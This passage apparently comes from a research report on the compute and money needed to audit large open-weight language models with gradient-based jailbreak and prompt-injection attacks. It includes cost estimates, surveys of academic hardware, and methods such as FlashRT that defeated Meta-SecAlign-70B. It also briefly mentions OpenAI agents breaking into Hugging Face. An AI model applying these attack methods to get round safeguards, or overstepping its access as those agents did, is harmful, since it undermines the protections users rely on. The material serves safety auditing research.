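Cards in the same server exchange data much faster than cards in different servers. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* lists 900 GB per second for each card in a server of H200s, counting both directions, or 450 GB each way. A network adapter between servers carries 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second each way, about a ninth of that speed.

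How much this matters depends on how the tester splits the model. In one step of GCG with 512 candidates, the model processes about 21,500 tokens. At 7,168 numbers per token and two bytes per number, the intermediate results after each layer take up about 0.3 GB. With tensor parallelism, a standard transformer has to combine results of this size from all the cards twice per layer, or 57 GB per step over 93 layers. At the speed assumed earlier, sixteen H200s would need 0.7 seconds for the arithmetic, while sending 57 GB through a single adapter would take 1.1 seconds. Good servers split the traffic across several adapters, but on a cheap cloud with ordinary Ethernet, the cards could be idle most of the time.

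With pipeline parallelism, one server sends its results to the other only once per forward pass, so the servers exchange 0.3 GB instead of 57 GB, but they sit idle some of the time.

For two H200 servers, vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) specifies tensor parallelism across all 16 GPUs and requires InfiniBand, a fast type of network common in supercomputers. The model still ran on Hyperstack's servers, which had only Ethernet, but a slower network makes every GPU-hour less productive.

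The software also takes more work. In Hyperstack's set-up, every server needed its own copy of the weights on disk, so the four servers downloaded 6.24 TB in total, which took about 32 minutes in parallel. The servers had to share a private network, with a firewall that let them reach each other on every port. The model then took 11 minutes to load and start. Lambda, another cloud company, instead uses about 1.9 TB of shared storage for two B200 servers. It warns that without certain settings, all the servers freeze the first time they try to exchange data.

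A later version of vLLM's instructions, *Kimi K3*, requires a recent Nvidia driver, which a tester may not be able to install on a university cluster. It also gives a workaround for a start-up failure that occurs when the operating system lacks a feature the network cards need. An experienced engineer can solve these problems without much trouble, but safety researchers who have only used one GPU have probably not met them, and will be paying for 16 or 32 GPUs while they solve them.

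### What the cards cost

GPU rental prices rose in 2026. The clearest evidence comes from Nebius, a large cloud company, because its old and new prices are for the same cards from the same seller. According to a Chinese news report, TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%* (2026), Nebius raised its hourly prices from 1 October, from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100, $4.50 to $5.40 for an H200, $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200 and $7.85 to $9.50 for a B300, which are increases of 17% to 21%.

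Broader measures also show rental prices rising. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers. The median for the newest group of cards, which includes the B200 and B300, rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Some of that rise must come from expensive new models joining the group. The median for the group that includes the H100 and H200 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, but that group also contains older and much weaker cards.

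Availability was also a problem. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis compared trying to rent a cluster in the spring of 2026 to trying to buy drugs. But the market has moved in both directions. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers. In the last week of November, the estimated rental price of a B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, while the B200's rose 4.7% to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). H100 and H200 prices also rose that week.

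Testers who shop around can pay much less than Nebius charges. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74. In July, Hyperstack charged $80 an hour for 32 H100s, or $2.50 each. Its "spot" rate was $64 for all 32, but the company may take spot machines back whenever it needs them.

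The table uses Nebius's October prices for every row to keep the rows comparable. The third column is the size of the weights divided by the memory of one card. The fourth is the number of cards in a set-up described by the developers, vLLM or a cloud company. For Llama, that number comes instead from the memory estimate for a short attack.

| Model and format | Weights | Fewest cards that hold the weights | Cards in a practical set-up | Rent per hour |
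|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 4-bit | 1,561 GB | 12 H200 | 16 H200 | $86 |
| Kimi K3, 4-bit | 1,561 GB | 20 H100 | 32 H100 | $144 |
| Kimi K3, 4-bit | 1,561 GB | 6 B300 | 8 B300 | $76 |
| Mistral Large 4, quantized | at most 768 GB | at most 4 B200 | 4 B200 | $34 |
| Mistral Large 3, 8-bit | about 675 GB | 5 H200 | 8 H200 | $43 |
| Kimi K2.6, 4-bit | 594 GB | 5 H200 | 8 H200 | $43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 16-bit | 140 GB | 2 H100 | 2 H100 | $9 |
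| Mistral Small 4, 8-bit | about 119 GB | 2 H100 | 2 H100 | $9 |

The B300 is the most expensive card but the cheapest choice for K3, because one server of B300s costs less per hour than two servers of H200s. Using a single server also avoids the network between servers. The old 80 GB cards, which universities are more likely to own already, are the worst option for anyone who has to rent.

Buying GPUs makes sense only if they will be in constant use. *Data Center GPU Prices* (Laurent, 2026), which collects estimates from other price guides, lists an H100 at roughly $25,000 to $31,000 and an H200 at $30,000 to $55,000. The 16 H200s for K3 would cost $480,000 to $880,000, excluding servers and electricity. At $86 an hour, the same amount would cover renting them day and night for about eight to fourteen months.

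### From one attack to an audit

An audit consists of many attacks. The tester needs a range of harmful requests, because a model may refuse some kinds more reliably than others. GCG picks its candidates partly at random, so one failed run is weak evidence and the tester should repeat it. The broad failure of published defences against the attacks of Nasr and colleagues shows why a single standard method is not enough either. And if the model comes with optional protections, such as a filter on its inputs, each combination needs its own tests. The total is

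$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{prompts} \times \text{runs} \times \text{methods} \times \text{defences} \times C_{\text{attack}}}{3600 \times S}$$

where $C_{\text{attack}}$ is the number of FLOPs in one attack and $S$ is the number of FLOPs each GPU performs per second.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and $10^{18}$ FLOPs per attack, which pays for a little over 300 steps of GCG. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second, 50 prompts take

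$$\frac{50 \times 10^{18}}{3600 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 35 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

for one run of one method against one defence. On H100s from Nebius, this costs about $156.

If the tester runs each attack three times, uses four methods, and tests the model on its own and with each of two protections, the work grows 36-fold to 1,250 GPU-hours. That would cost about $5,600, or $3,400 at October's transaction price. With two H100s, the minimum for a model of this size, the audit would take 26 days even if both ran nonstop.

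The same audit of K3 takes surprisingly little extra computation, because K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token instead of 70 billion. An attack with the same number of steps takes about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, and the whole audit takes about 1,860 GPU-hours. On 16 H200s, it would take just under five days and cost about $10,000. K3's weights take up eleven times as much memory as those of the 70-billion-parameter model, but the audit costs less than twice as much because the extra GPUs also finish the work faster.

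The $10,000 estimate assumes that each card runs as fast as it would on a smaller model, but the cards will probably be slower. They have to wait for data from the other server, and the work of sending tokens to hundreds of experts is hard to spread evenly. At a quarter of the assumed speed, the audit would take 19 days and cost about $40,000.

The choice of methods can matter just as much. If one of the four methods needed as much computation as the attack in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, which uses 9.4 times as much as ordinary GCG, the total cost would roughly triple, to about $31,000 for K3 at full speed and $17,000 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Testers also have to develop any attack tailored to a new defence, and the formula leaves out the runs they discard because of bugs.

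The size of the model adds the most expense during those discarded hours. An hour of debugging costs $4.50 on a model that fits on one H100 and $86 on one that needs two servers of H200s. A researcher who takes 40 hours to get gradients flowing correctly through K3 has spent almost $3,500 before the first real attack. Researchers can do some of this work on a smaller model or on fewer cards, but errors that involve the network between servers appear only when all the cards are running.

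### A newcomer's bill for Kimi K2.5

*White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model*, a post from early 2026, shows how these costs affected its writer, a former quantitative trader who had been working on AI safety for a little over a month. The trader wanted to test how easily someone with the weights could change the behaviour of Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K2.6 with about a trillion parameters.

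Running the model took five H200s at a total of $18 an hour, which matches the minimum for K2.6 in the table. The whole project cost $650 in GPU rent. The trader guessed that repeating it with working code and a better understanding of the model would cost at most $150, which implies that more than three quarters of the money went on learning how to do it.

Downloading the model took about an hour on a weekday and three and a half hours at a weekend, and its files had to be on storage attached to the cluster that would run it. The trader saved money by renting one H200 at $3.50 an hour for the preparation and starting the other four only to run the model.

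The model's design caused other problems. The experts' parameters were in a 4-bit format, which the standard software decoded so slowly that loading the model would have taken hours, at $18 an hour. An AI coding assistant didn't recognise the problem until the trader pointed it out. Many common research tools are also built for models that use every part of a layer for every token, which a mixture-of-experts model does not do. K2.5 was about a month old, so there was little existing code to reuse. "I now understand why most research isn't done on the biggest best models," the trader wrote.

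Computing costs also limited the tests. Because the model was so large, the trader used only the cheapest kinds of intervention, none of which required a gradient search. To save on computing, the trader generated long answers to just 16 of 200 harmful questions.

Five cards cost $18 an hour in total, so $650 pays for at most 36 hours. Running the 16 H200s that K3 needs for 36 hours would cost about $3,100 at October 2026 prices. A gradient-based audit like the one worked out above would be an additional cost.

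## How much computing do outside researchers have, and which models do they test?

The most widely cited figures on academic hardware come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). In a small survey in April 2024, the team asked AI researchers at universities what hardware each could use for a single project. They circulated the questionnaire for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack channels shared by several universities. Fifty people at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them PhD students.

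The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most common GPUs were the RTX 3090 (a desktop card with 24 GB of memory), the A6000 (48 GB) and the A100 (80 GB). Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s, then the newest generation.

The table shows which models fit in the memory of such set-ups during a gradient-based attack on a short input. By the earlier estimates, the attack needs about 17 GB of memory for Llama 3.1 8B and 147 GB for Llama 3.1 70B. For the two Kimi models, the table includes only the weights, which take up 594 GB and 1,561 GB.

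| Set-up | Total memory | Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit | Llama 3.1 70B, 16-bit | Kimi K2.6, 4-bit | Kimi K3, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 RTX 3090 | 96 GB | fits | too large | too large | too large |
| 4 A6000 | 192 GB | fits | fits | too large | too large |
| 4 A100 | 320 GB | fits | fits | too large | too large |
| 16 A100 | 1,280 GB | fits | fits | fits | too large |

Sixteen A100s normally fill two servers, and 41% of respondents said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several servers. One respondent called the missing connection between servers "a bummer for fitting any greater than 7B-parameter models". Of the respondents, 66% rated their satisfaction with their cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. Some complained about queues, which could last two or three days and grew longer before conference deadlines.

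Renting could fill the gap, but 85% of respondents had no budget for it. Khandelwal and colleagues point out that universities have a good reason to buy, since a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving the same machine from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. That comparison applies to a lab that keeps its GPUs busy all year. Someone auditing Kimi K3 needs 16 or more GPUs for only a week or so, so renting makes more sense.

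These percentages are rough because the survey had only 50 respondents, so a few different people could shift any of them by several points. Respondents also chose to take part, and researchers unhappy with their cluster may be more likely to answer a survey about it. The survey covered AI research in general, not safety testing.

### Newer evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still relies on a 2024 survey with the same results to describe how much computing academics have. But two larger studies have counted the GPUs used for published papers and found similar numbers.

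*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. It also reports a survey of 229 first authors, mostly academics, about 312 papers. The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, and most projects used between one and eight. The A100 was the most common GPU, and Llama was the most common model family.

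Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three conferences on language processing, of which 5,360 gave both the type and the number of GPUs. The median paper's hardware had a theoretical peak speed of 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, almost exactly the speed of four A100s. The growth came mainly from newer cards and from set-ups of three to eight GPUs. In 2025, only 11.7% of the papers that gave a number of GPUs used nine or more, which is more than one standard server holds.

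These studies count only the hardware that researchers used for finished papers. A team that used four GPUs may have had 64, and some projects that needed that many may never have become papers. Published GPU counts also tend to be too low. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published count with the number the first author gave them. The author's number was higher for 46% of the papers and lower for 15%.

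Neither study looks at safety testing separately. Hao and colleagues found a lower median for security papers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

No survey appears to cover safety researchers outside universities, although they would do many of the independent audits, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers of new American models now get days instead of weeks to study a model. They often share one endpoint with other testers and soon hit its usage limits, while the tests need more and more computing. These complaints concern models that companies run themselves. Testers of an open-weight model have no pre-release deadline, and no usage limits if they run their own copy, but they have to obtain the GPUs.

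### The gap between universities and companies

Companies have much more hardware. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) compared the equipment reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. Groups with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as other groups, and around 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best academic set-ups. Chen and colleagues also found that groups with industry authors used more powerful hardware, after adjusting for each paper's year, conference and topic.

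The gap is widest in building large models. From 650 notable models, Besiroglu and colleagues picked out those that took the most computing for their time. Academic labs made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. The researchers warn that universities will therefore do less of the critical evaluation of such models.

That conclusion does not follow directly for open-weight models, because an input attack needs far less memory than training and doesn't require repeating the months of computing that produced the weights. Besiroglu and colleagues describe academics turning to models that companies have already trained. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. But BERT is small enough to fit on almost any GPU, unlike the largest open models of 2026.

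The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that independent researchers and smaller organisations often lack the computing, money and infrastructure to study training methods as well as company researchers can. It also says that advances in open-weight models may help more researchers study highly capable systems. That benefit depends on how many researchers can run the models.

### Countries and institutions

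Access to GPUs varies widely by country and institution. A respondent from Oman told Khandelwal and colleagues that GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East, while one in Switzerland expected a national initiative to give the country's universities 10,000 H100s. Kimi K3 needs 32 H100s, a small fraction of that number. A professor at an American liberal arts college had only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s.

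The type of institution can matter as much as the country. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found that 55 of 64 universities run their own computing cluster, but only 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences do. Researchers can't always use the cluster on their campus. Ten of the German clusters serve only particular research groups, and twelve generally require a peer-reviewed proposal. The study classifies clusters by their CPUs, so its totals are a poor guide to GPU capacity. Fourteen of the country's 87 academic clusters were among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in November 2025, and only five of those relied mainly on GPUs.

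In the United States, Allen and Taufer compared 146 universities in the top category for research activity. The median university spent $6.1 million a year on computing research in states that qualify for a federal programme to make them more competitive in research, and $14.9 million in other states. The gap between departments also widened between the two most recent annual surveys. Research spending at the 90th percentile of departments that grant PhDs rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending in the bottom quarter barely grew. National computing programmes are meant to reduce these gaps, but universities in the top category accounted for about 71% of their users from 2014 to 2023.

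Shared machines are also less suited to exploratory work. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) reports on a workshop that the US National Science Foundation funded in May 2024. Participants said that researchers had to write competitive proposals describing what they would do and what they expected to find. This is hard when the work is open-ended, as it is for an auditor looking for an attack that works against a new defence. Many groups preferred small clusters of their own that were always available, even though PhD students then spent their time replacing failed machines and updating software.

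### The models in attack papers

If outsiders test what they can run, attack papers should mostly feature small models. The table below covers six papers from 2025 and 2026. Four came from searches of preprints posted since January 2025 for GCG and other gradient-based attacks: *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, *TAO-Attack*, *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), and *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025). The other two, by Eddoubi and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, are included because the sizes of their target models are clear.

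This is a small convenience sample, and some of the papers may include a side experiment on a larger model. The comparison column uses DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek (671 billion parameters, released in January 2025) and Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI (about a trillion parameters, released in July 2025).

| Paper | Date | Largest target identified | Largest open models at the time | How many times larger |
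|---|---|---|---|---|
| *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* | February 2025 | Llama 3 8B | 671 billion | 84 |
| Mu and colleagues | 2025 | Llama-2-13B | 671 billion to 1 trillion | 52 to 77 |
| *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* | September 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 1 trillion | about 50 |
| *TAO-Attack* | March 2026 | Qwen3-8B | 1 trillion | 125 |
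| Eddoubi and colleagues | 2026 | about 7 billion | at least 1 trillion | at least 140 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2026 | Llama 3.1 70B | at least 1 trillion | at least 14 |

Five of the six studies tested no model larger than 20 billion parameters. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* presents its attack on the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b as a first, at an "unprecedented scale" for such attacks. Yet that model takes up about 40 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on a single A100. Wang and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, but they were trying to reduce the memory that attacks need.

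Parameter counts overstate the gap in computation because most of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The counts reflect the gap in memory fairly well, though 4-bit formats narrow it.

The small size of the tested models would matter less if results carried over reliably to larger ones. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of common mistakes in research on language models and security, warns against assuming that they do. Its example of the "proxy fallacy" is a paper that tests an attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and claims the attack works on much larger or proprietary models.

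### Is computing the reason?

Researchers may attack small models because they have few GPUs. For models with a trillion parameters or more, lack of memory is enough to explain why researchers don't test them. The typical respondent's four GPUs could not hold Kimi K2.6, let alone K3, and most respondents had no money to rent more. Other obstacles may exist, but few academics would have enough memory to run these models and encounter them.

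Memory alone does not explain why so few papers attack 70-billion-parameter models. Four A100s or four A6000s have enough memory for Llama 3.1 70B with short inputs, and these cards were already common in 2024.

Running time may explain part of this. Mu and colleagues report that GCG took 27 to 33 minutes per request on Llama-2-13B, using A800 cards, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. They tested 50 requests with attack texts of two lengths, using both GCG and a modified version of it, which comes to about 97 GPU-hours by their timings. The same comparison on a 70-billion-parameter model would take roughly 520 GPU-hours, or between five and six days on four cards in constant use. In practice it would take longer, because splitting a model across cards leaves some of them idle at times. A researcher who can book four GPUs for days at a time could run the comparison once, but would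 struggle to repeat it after finding a bug or to add several more methods.

Some academics do look inside models of this size when the method needs less computation. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to detect lies from the activations of four models, the largest being a Llama with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen with 72 billion. They work at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, which are better equipped than most universities. They used at most 3,000 queries per model, and recording activations takes only forward passes. By comparison, a single GCG attack of 500 steps tests 256,000 candidates, though each one is short. This suggests that at 70 billion parameters, computation is a bigger obstacle than memory.

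### Habit and comparison

Researchers also choose small models because earlier papers did. All three models that Mu and colleagues attacked in 2025, Vicuna-7B and two versions of Llama 2, date from 2023. Newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters would have needed about the same hardware, so a shortage of GPUs can't explain the choice of such old ones. Researchers may use them to compare their results with earlier ones. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026), for instance, cites GCG's 2023 success rates of 100% on Vicuna-7B and 88% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Anyone who wants to show that a new method improves on those rates has to run it on the same models.

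This explains why researchers test small models, but not why they leave out large ones, since they could test both. Mu and colleagues added Llama-2-13B because they wanted a more demanding test. They worked at a laboratory of 360, a Chinese security company that presumably had more hardware than a typical university group, yet they tested nothing larger. One paper is weak evidence, and companies ration their GPUs too, but this suggests that reviewers and readers accept results on small models. If so, a researcher gains little by spending another week of GPU time on a large one.

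Computing may also lie behind the habit itself. Small models probably became the standard partly because most people could run them.

### Engineering and skilled people

Large models take more engineering work. Besiroglu and colleagues list money and expertise in running clusters as separate causes of the divide, and note that machine learning PhD students often work alone or in small teams, without dedicated engineers. The former trader who experimented on Kimi K2.5 probably spent most of the budget learning how to handle the model.

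Engineering difficulty is a better explanation for why researchers leave out mixture-of-experts models than for why they leave out 70-billion-parameter ones. Llama 3.1 70B has the same basic design as the 8-billion-parameter version, and standard software can split it across several cards. At least one mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-20b, is also within reach. Debugging large models takes much more computing, so a lack of engineers is hard to separate in practice from a lack of computing.

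*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that people matter more than computing. It reports a 2022 survey of American AI researchers, mostly academics, which received 410 complete and 123 partial replies. Asked about their most significant project, 90% said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, and 52% said the same of large amounts of computing. If their budget doubled, about half would spend first on hiring and about a fifth on computing. Respondents reported rejecting or abandoning projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of computing, and 43% had never rejected one because of computing.

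This survey was more than ten times the size of the one by Khandelwal and colleagues and drew on a proper list of researchers. But it took place before ChatGPT and GCG, and it covered fields such as robotics, where few projects involve a huge language model. Even so, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked computing. Heavy users of computing were more worried about getting enough, and anyone attacking a model the size of K3 would be a heavy user.

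Asking researchers whether they feel constrained can understate the shortage of computing, because someone who gave up on large models years ago may truthfully report that computing is not a problem. In an interview with AIhub, the researchers who ran the survey suggested that academics with little computing had already moved into subfields and projects that didn't need much. Participants in the workshop that Gil and Jha describe agreed that the available machines shape what academics choose to study.

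Safety organisations do seem short of experienced people. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, held in late 2025 by MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers. It concludes that organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, worry that AI companies are drawing professors and students away from universities. A general shortage of people would mean fewer attack papers of every kind. It would shift the remaining papers towards small models only if large models required scarcer skills, which would be engineering skills.

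### Legal risk

Fear of legal trouble is a weak explanation for the focus on smaller models in attack papers. Meta released the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 under the same licence, so the licence gives no reason to attack only the smaller one. Researchers who run a model on their own hardware also have no service provider that could close their account. The risk is greater for those who use a hosted endpoint or rent a server, because the company's terms may forbid attempts to produce harmful output. Researchers are more likely to need these services for larger models, so legal worries might add to the effect of scarce hardware.

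Permission matters far more when the model is closed. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation in 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved, so more GPUs would not have helped them.

### How to tell the explanations apart

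Models that are new and large but need little computation to attack could help show what limits researchers' choice of models. Mistral Small 4, for example, takes up about 119 GB at 8 bits, so four A6000s could hold it. It uses only 6.5 billion parameters per token, so each step of GCG should take about as much computation as on the 7-billion-parameter models that researchers already attack. If researchers still avoid models like this one, the obstacle is more likely to be software, habit or lack of interest than hardware. If attacks on them become common while attacks on Llama 3.1 70B remain rare, the obstacle was probably running time.

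Comparing papers by their authors' employers would also help show whether hardware is the main limit. If it is, papers from companies and unusually well-equipped universities should attack larger models than other papers from the same year. This comparison needs a systematic sample of attack papers that records each author's employer, each target model and the GPUs used. Missing data would be a problem, since only 17% of the papers Hao and colleagues examined reported how many GPUs were used.

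Someone could also survey researchers about which models they considered, which ones they dropped and why. The survey would have to include people whose projects failed or never started, because those projects don't appear in published papers.

The strongest evidence would come from giving some researchers more computing and seeing what they do with it. Programmes that award GPU time usually have more applicants than they can support, so they could compare safety researchers who narrowly won an award with those who narrowly missed one, and check whether the winners went on to attack larger models. If the winners used the time for more runs on the same 8-billion-parameter models, a lack of hardware had not kept them from testing larger ones.

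## How far can an attack's memory and computing needs be cut?

Some ways of reducing an attack's memory and computing needs don't change its result and only require more time or extra graphics cards. Others estimate part of the calculation or use a different attack, so the new version may fail where the original would have succeeded.

### The weights

For short inputs, the model's weights take up almost all of the minimum memory an attack needs. Splitting the model over several cards reduces the memory needed on each card but not the total, which can grow, as it did when Hyperstack ran Kimi K3.

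The alternative is offloading. The weights stay in the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger and much cheaper, and the program copies them to the GPU one layer at a time. The results are the same, but the copying takes time. A current connection between the two kinds of memory (PCIe 5.0) carries about 50 GB per second in practice, so copying the 140 GB of Llama 3.1 70B takes 2.8 seconds. A step of GCG uses every layer three times: in the forward pass for the gradient, in the backward pass and in the candidate tests. The copying therefore takes

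$$3 \times \frac{140}{50} = 8.4 \text{ seconds}$$

per step. The arithmetic takes another 7.8 seconds on an H100 at the speed assumed earlier, and the two can partly overlap. A 500-step attack would take about two hours on one card, compared with 64 minutes if the card could hold the whole model.

That penalty is mild because GCG can run hundreds of candidates through each layer while that layer is loaded, whereas a chatbot running this way has to copy all the weights again for every token it writes. The programmer has to plan for this, though, because ordinary offloading software copies the whole model for each group of candidates. With eight groups of 64, a step would need ten copies, which would take 28 seconds.

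### The activations

A program can also discard most activations during the forward pass and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. It keeps only the input of each layer, which takes $2nh$ bytes, and reruns one layer at a time to recover the rest. If the attention software avoids storing its quadratic term, the memory for activations falls from $34nh\ell$ bytes to about

$$2nh\ell + 34nh$$

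bytes, where $n$ is the number of tokens, $h$ the width and $\ell$ the number of layers. For Llama 3.1 8B with an input of 32,000 tokens, that is 13 GB instead of 143 GB.

Gradient checkpointing requires one extra forward pass for each gradient. This adds about a third to the computation in training, but only about 1% in GCG, because nearly all of GCG's computation goes into testing candidates. It saves little memory on short inputs because their activations are already small.

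The other exact savings, smaller groups of candidates and the key-value cache, are already common in attack software.

### FlashRT

The key-value cache covers only the tokens before the attacker's text, so it helps less when a prompt injection sits in the middle of a long document. Wang and colleagues designed FlashRT, released in April 2026, for this case. It approximates both the gradient calculation and the testing of candidate tokens in each GCG step.

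When FlashRT tests a candidate, it also reuses stored keys and values for most of the tokens after the attacker's text. These are slightly wrong because they were computed for the best text found so far, not the candidate. FlashRT recomputes only the attacker's text, the user's question, the target, and the fifth of the later document that gets the most attention from the target. The other keys and values change little, since a candidate differs from the best text by only a token or so. In a check on Llama 3.1 8B, 96.2% of the tokens in the top fifth by attention remained in it after such a change. Choosing which tokens to recompute at random worked nearly as often, but the search took 716 seconds instead of 489.

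FlashRT computes the gradient by running the backward pass on a shortened input that contains a random fifth of the document. A rough gradient is good enough because FlashRT uses it only to propose candidate changes, which it then tests. A poor candidate wastes one test before the program rejects it. An error in the test does more harm because the search may keep a change that made the attack worse. If the search stalls, FlashRT resamples the document and computes a new gradient.

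One comparison supports this reasoning. Wang and colleagues ran the whole search, including the tests, on documents cut to a fifth of their sentences. On three sets of prompt injections, the resulting attacks succeeded 54% to 64% of the time on the full documents, compared with 94% to 100% for FlashRT.

The experiments covered ten models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters and the first 50 examples from each of six datasets. The attacker plants an instruction in a long document in the first three datasets in the table, and a false passage among 100 retrieved ones in the others. The table gives average peak memory and time per attack on Llama 3.1 8B. The improved version of nanoGCG adds techniques such as random restarts.

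| Dataset | Memory, nanoGCG | Memory, FlashRT | Time, nanoGCG | Time, improved nanoGCG | Time, FlashRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 90 GB | 42 GB | 53 min | 70 min | 16 min |
| NarrativeQA | 165 GB | 54 GB | 46 min | 45 min | 17 min |
| GovReport | 83 GB | 36 GB | 61 min | 19 min | 9 min |
| NQ | 84 GB | 30 GB | 29 min | 23 min | 8 min |
| HotpotQA | 91 GB | 30 GB | 30 min | 21 min | 8 min |
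| MS-MARCO | 65 GB | 26 GB | 37 min | 15 min | 6 min |

Wang and colleagues describe FlashRT as two to seven times faster than nanoGCG. The higher figures are partly due to the restarts, which FlashRT also uses. FlashRT was 2.2 to 4.4 times faster than the improved nanoGCG, which had the same success rates on all six datasets.

The largest memory saving came with a 32,000-token input, where the peak fell from 264.1 GB to 65.7 GB. Subtracting the 16 GB of weights leaves 248 GB and 50 GB, a ratio of almost exactly five, as expected from using a fifth of the document. The same calculation explains the result for Llama 3.1 70B, where the earlier estimate for nanoGCG on NQ was 140 GB of weights and up to 340 GB for everything else. Adding a fifth of that 340 GB to the weights gives 208 GB, close to the 205 GB that FlashRT used.

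This made it possible to test Meta-SecAlign-70B, the larger version of Meta's model that resists prompt injection, on four cards. With documents of up to 16,000 tokens, a standard hand-written injection succeeded at most 6% of the time, so an auditor who tried only that would have passed the model. FlashRT succeeded 72% to 96% of the time and took 33 to 79 minutes per attack.

Wang and colleagues did not compare FlashRT with recomputing the activations exactly. By the estimate above, recomputation would cut the memory needed for the 32,000-token attack to roughly 33 GB (16 GB of weights, 13 GB of activations and 4 GB of cache), provided the program calculates output scores only for the target. Real programs use more memory than such estimates suggest, but recomputation might still need less than FlashRT. Recomputation would not save time, but a tester could combine it with FlashRT's approximate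 tests, which do.

FlashRT doesn't help audit whether a model refuses harmful requests, because those inputs are short. It also doesn't shrink the model's weights, which, even in the long-input attacks on Llama 3.1 70B, made up two thirds of the memory still needed.

### Predicted gradients

A program might not need a backward pass if a rough gradient is enough. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the activations at a middle layer of the model. They ran GCG with predicted gradients and exact candidate tests on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The success rate was about the same as for ordinary GCG (on Llama-2-7B, for example, 19.4% compared with 17.2%). Where the attack worked at all, it produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successes per second as ordinary GCG.

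Ciosek and colleagues ran 1.5 to 3 times as many attacks per second without the gradient, which implies that it had taken up between a third and two thirds of the time. They probably tested far fewer candidates per step than most auditors would, which would make the gradient a larger share of the work. Most auditors would gain less. In the H100 timings of ordinary GCG with 512 candidates, the gradient took only about 8% of each step, so removing it could save no more than that.

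The tester also has to fit the formula to real gradients, and refit it for each model and use, so someone must have enough memory for the backward pass at least once. For GCG, Ciosek and colleagues collected the data by running ordinary GCG on 80 requests, more than the 50 in the audit worked out earlier. For a simpler attack on a 3-billion-parameter model, fitting took about three to four minutes, and the time saved made up for this only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacks.

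It is also unclear how much the predictions contribute. Ciosek and colleagues' method did much better than unoptimised random text, but a more informative control would be to propose swaps at random and then test them exactly as GCG does.

The 532% gain that Ciosek and colleagues highlight is for a different attack, which makes a single change to the model's internal representation of the input. Successes per second on Qwen3-4B rose from 0.65 to 4.11, but the success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. This trade-off suits someone generating training examples in bulk, but not an auditor who wants to know whether any attack works on a given request.

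### Continuous relaxations

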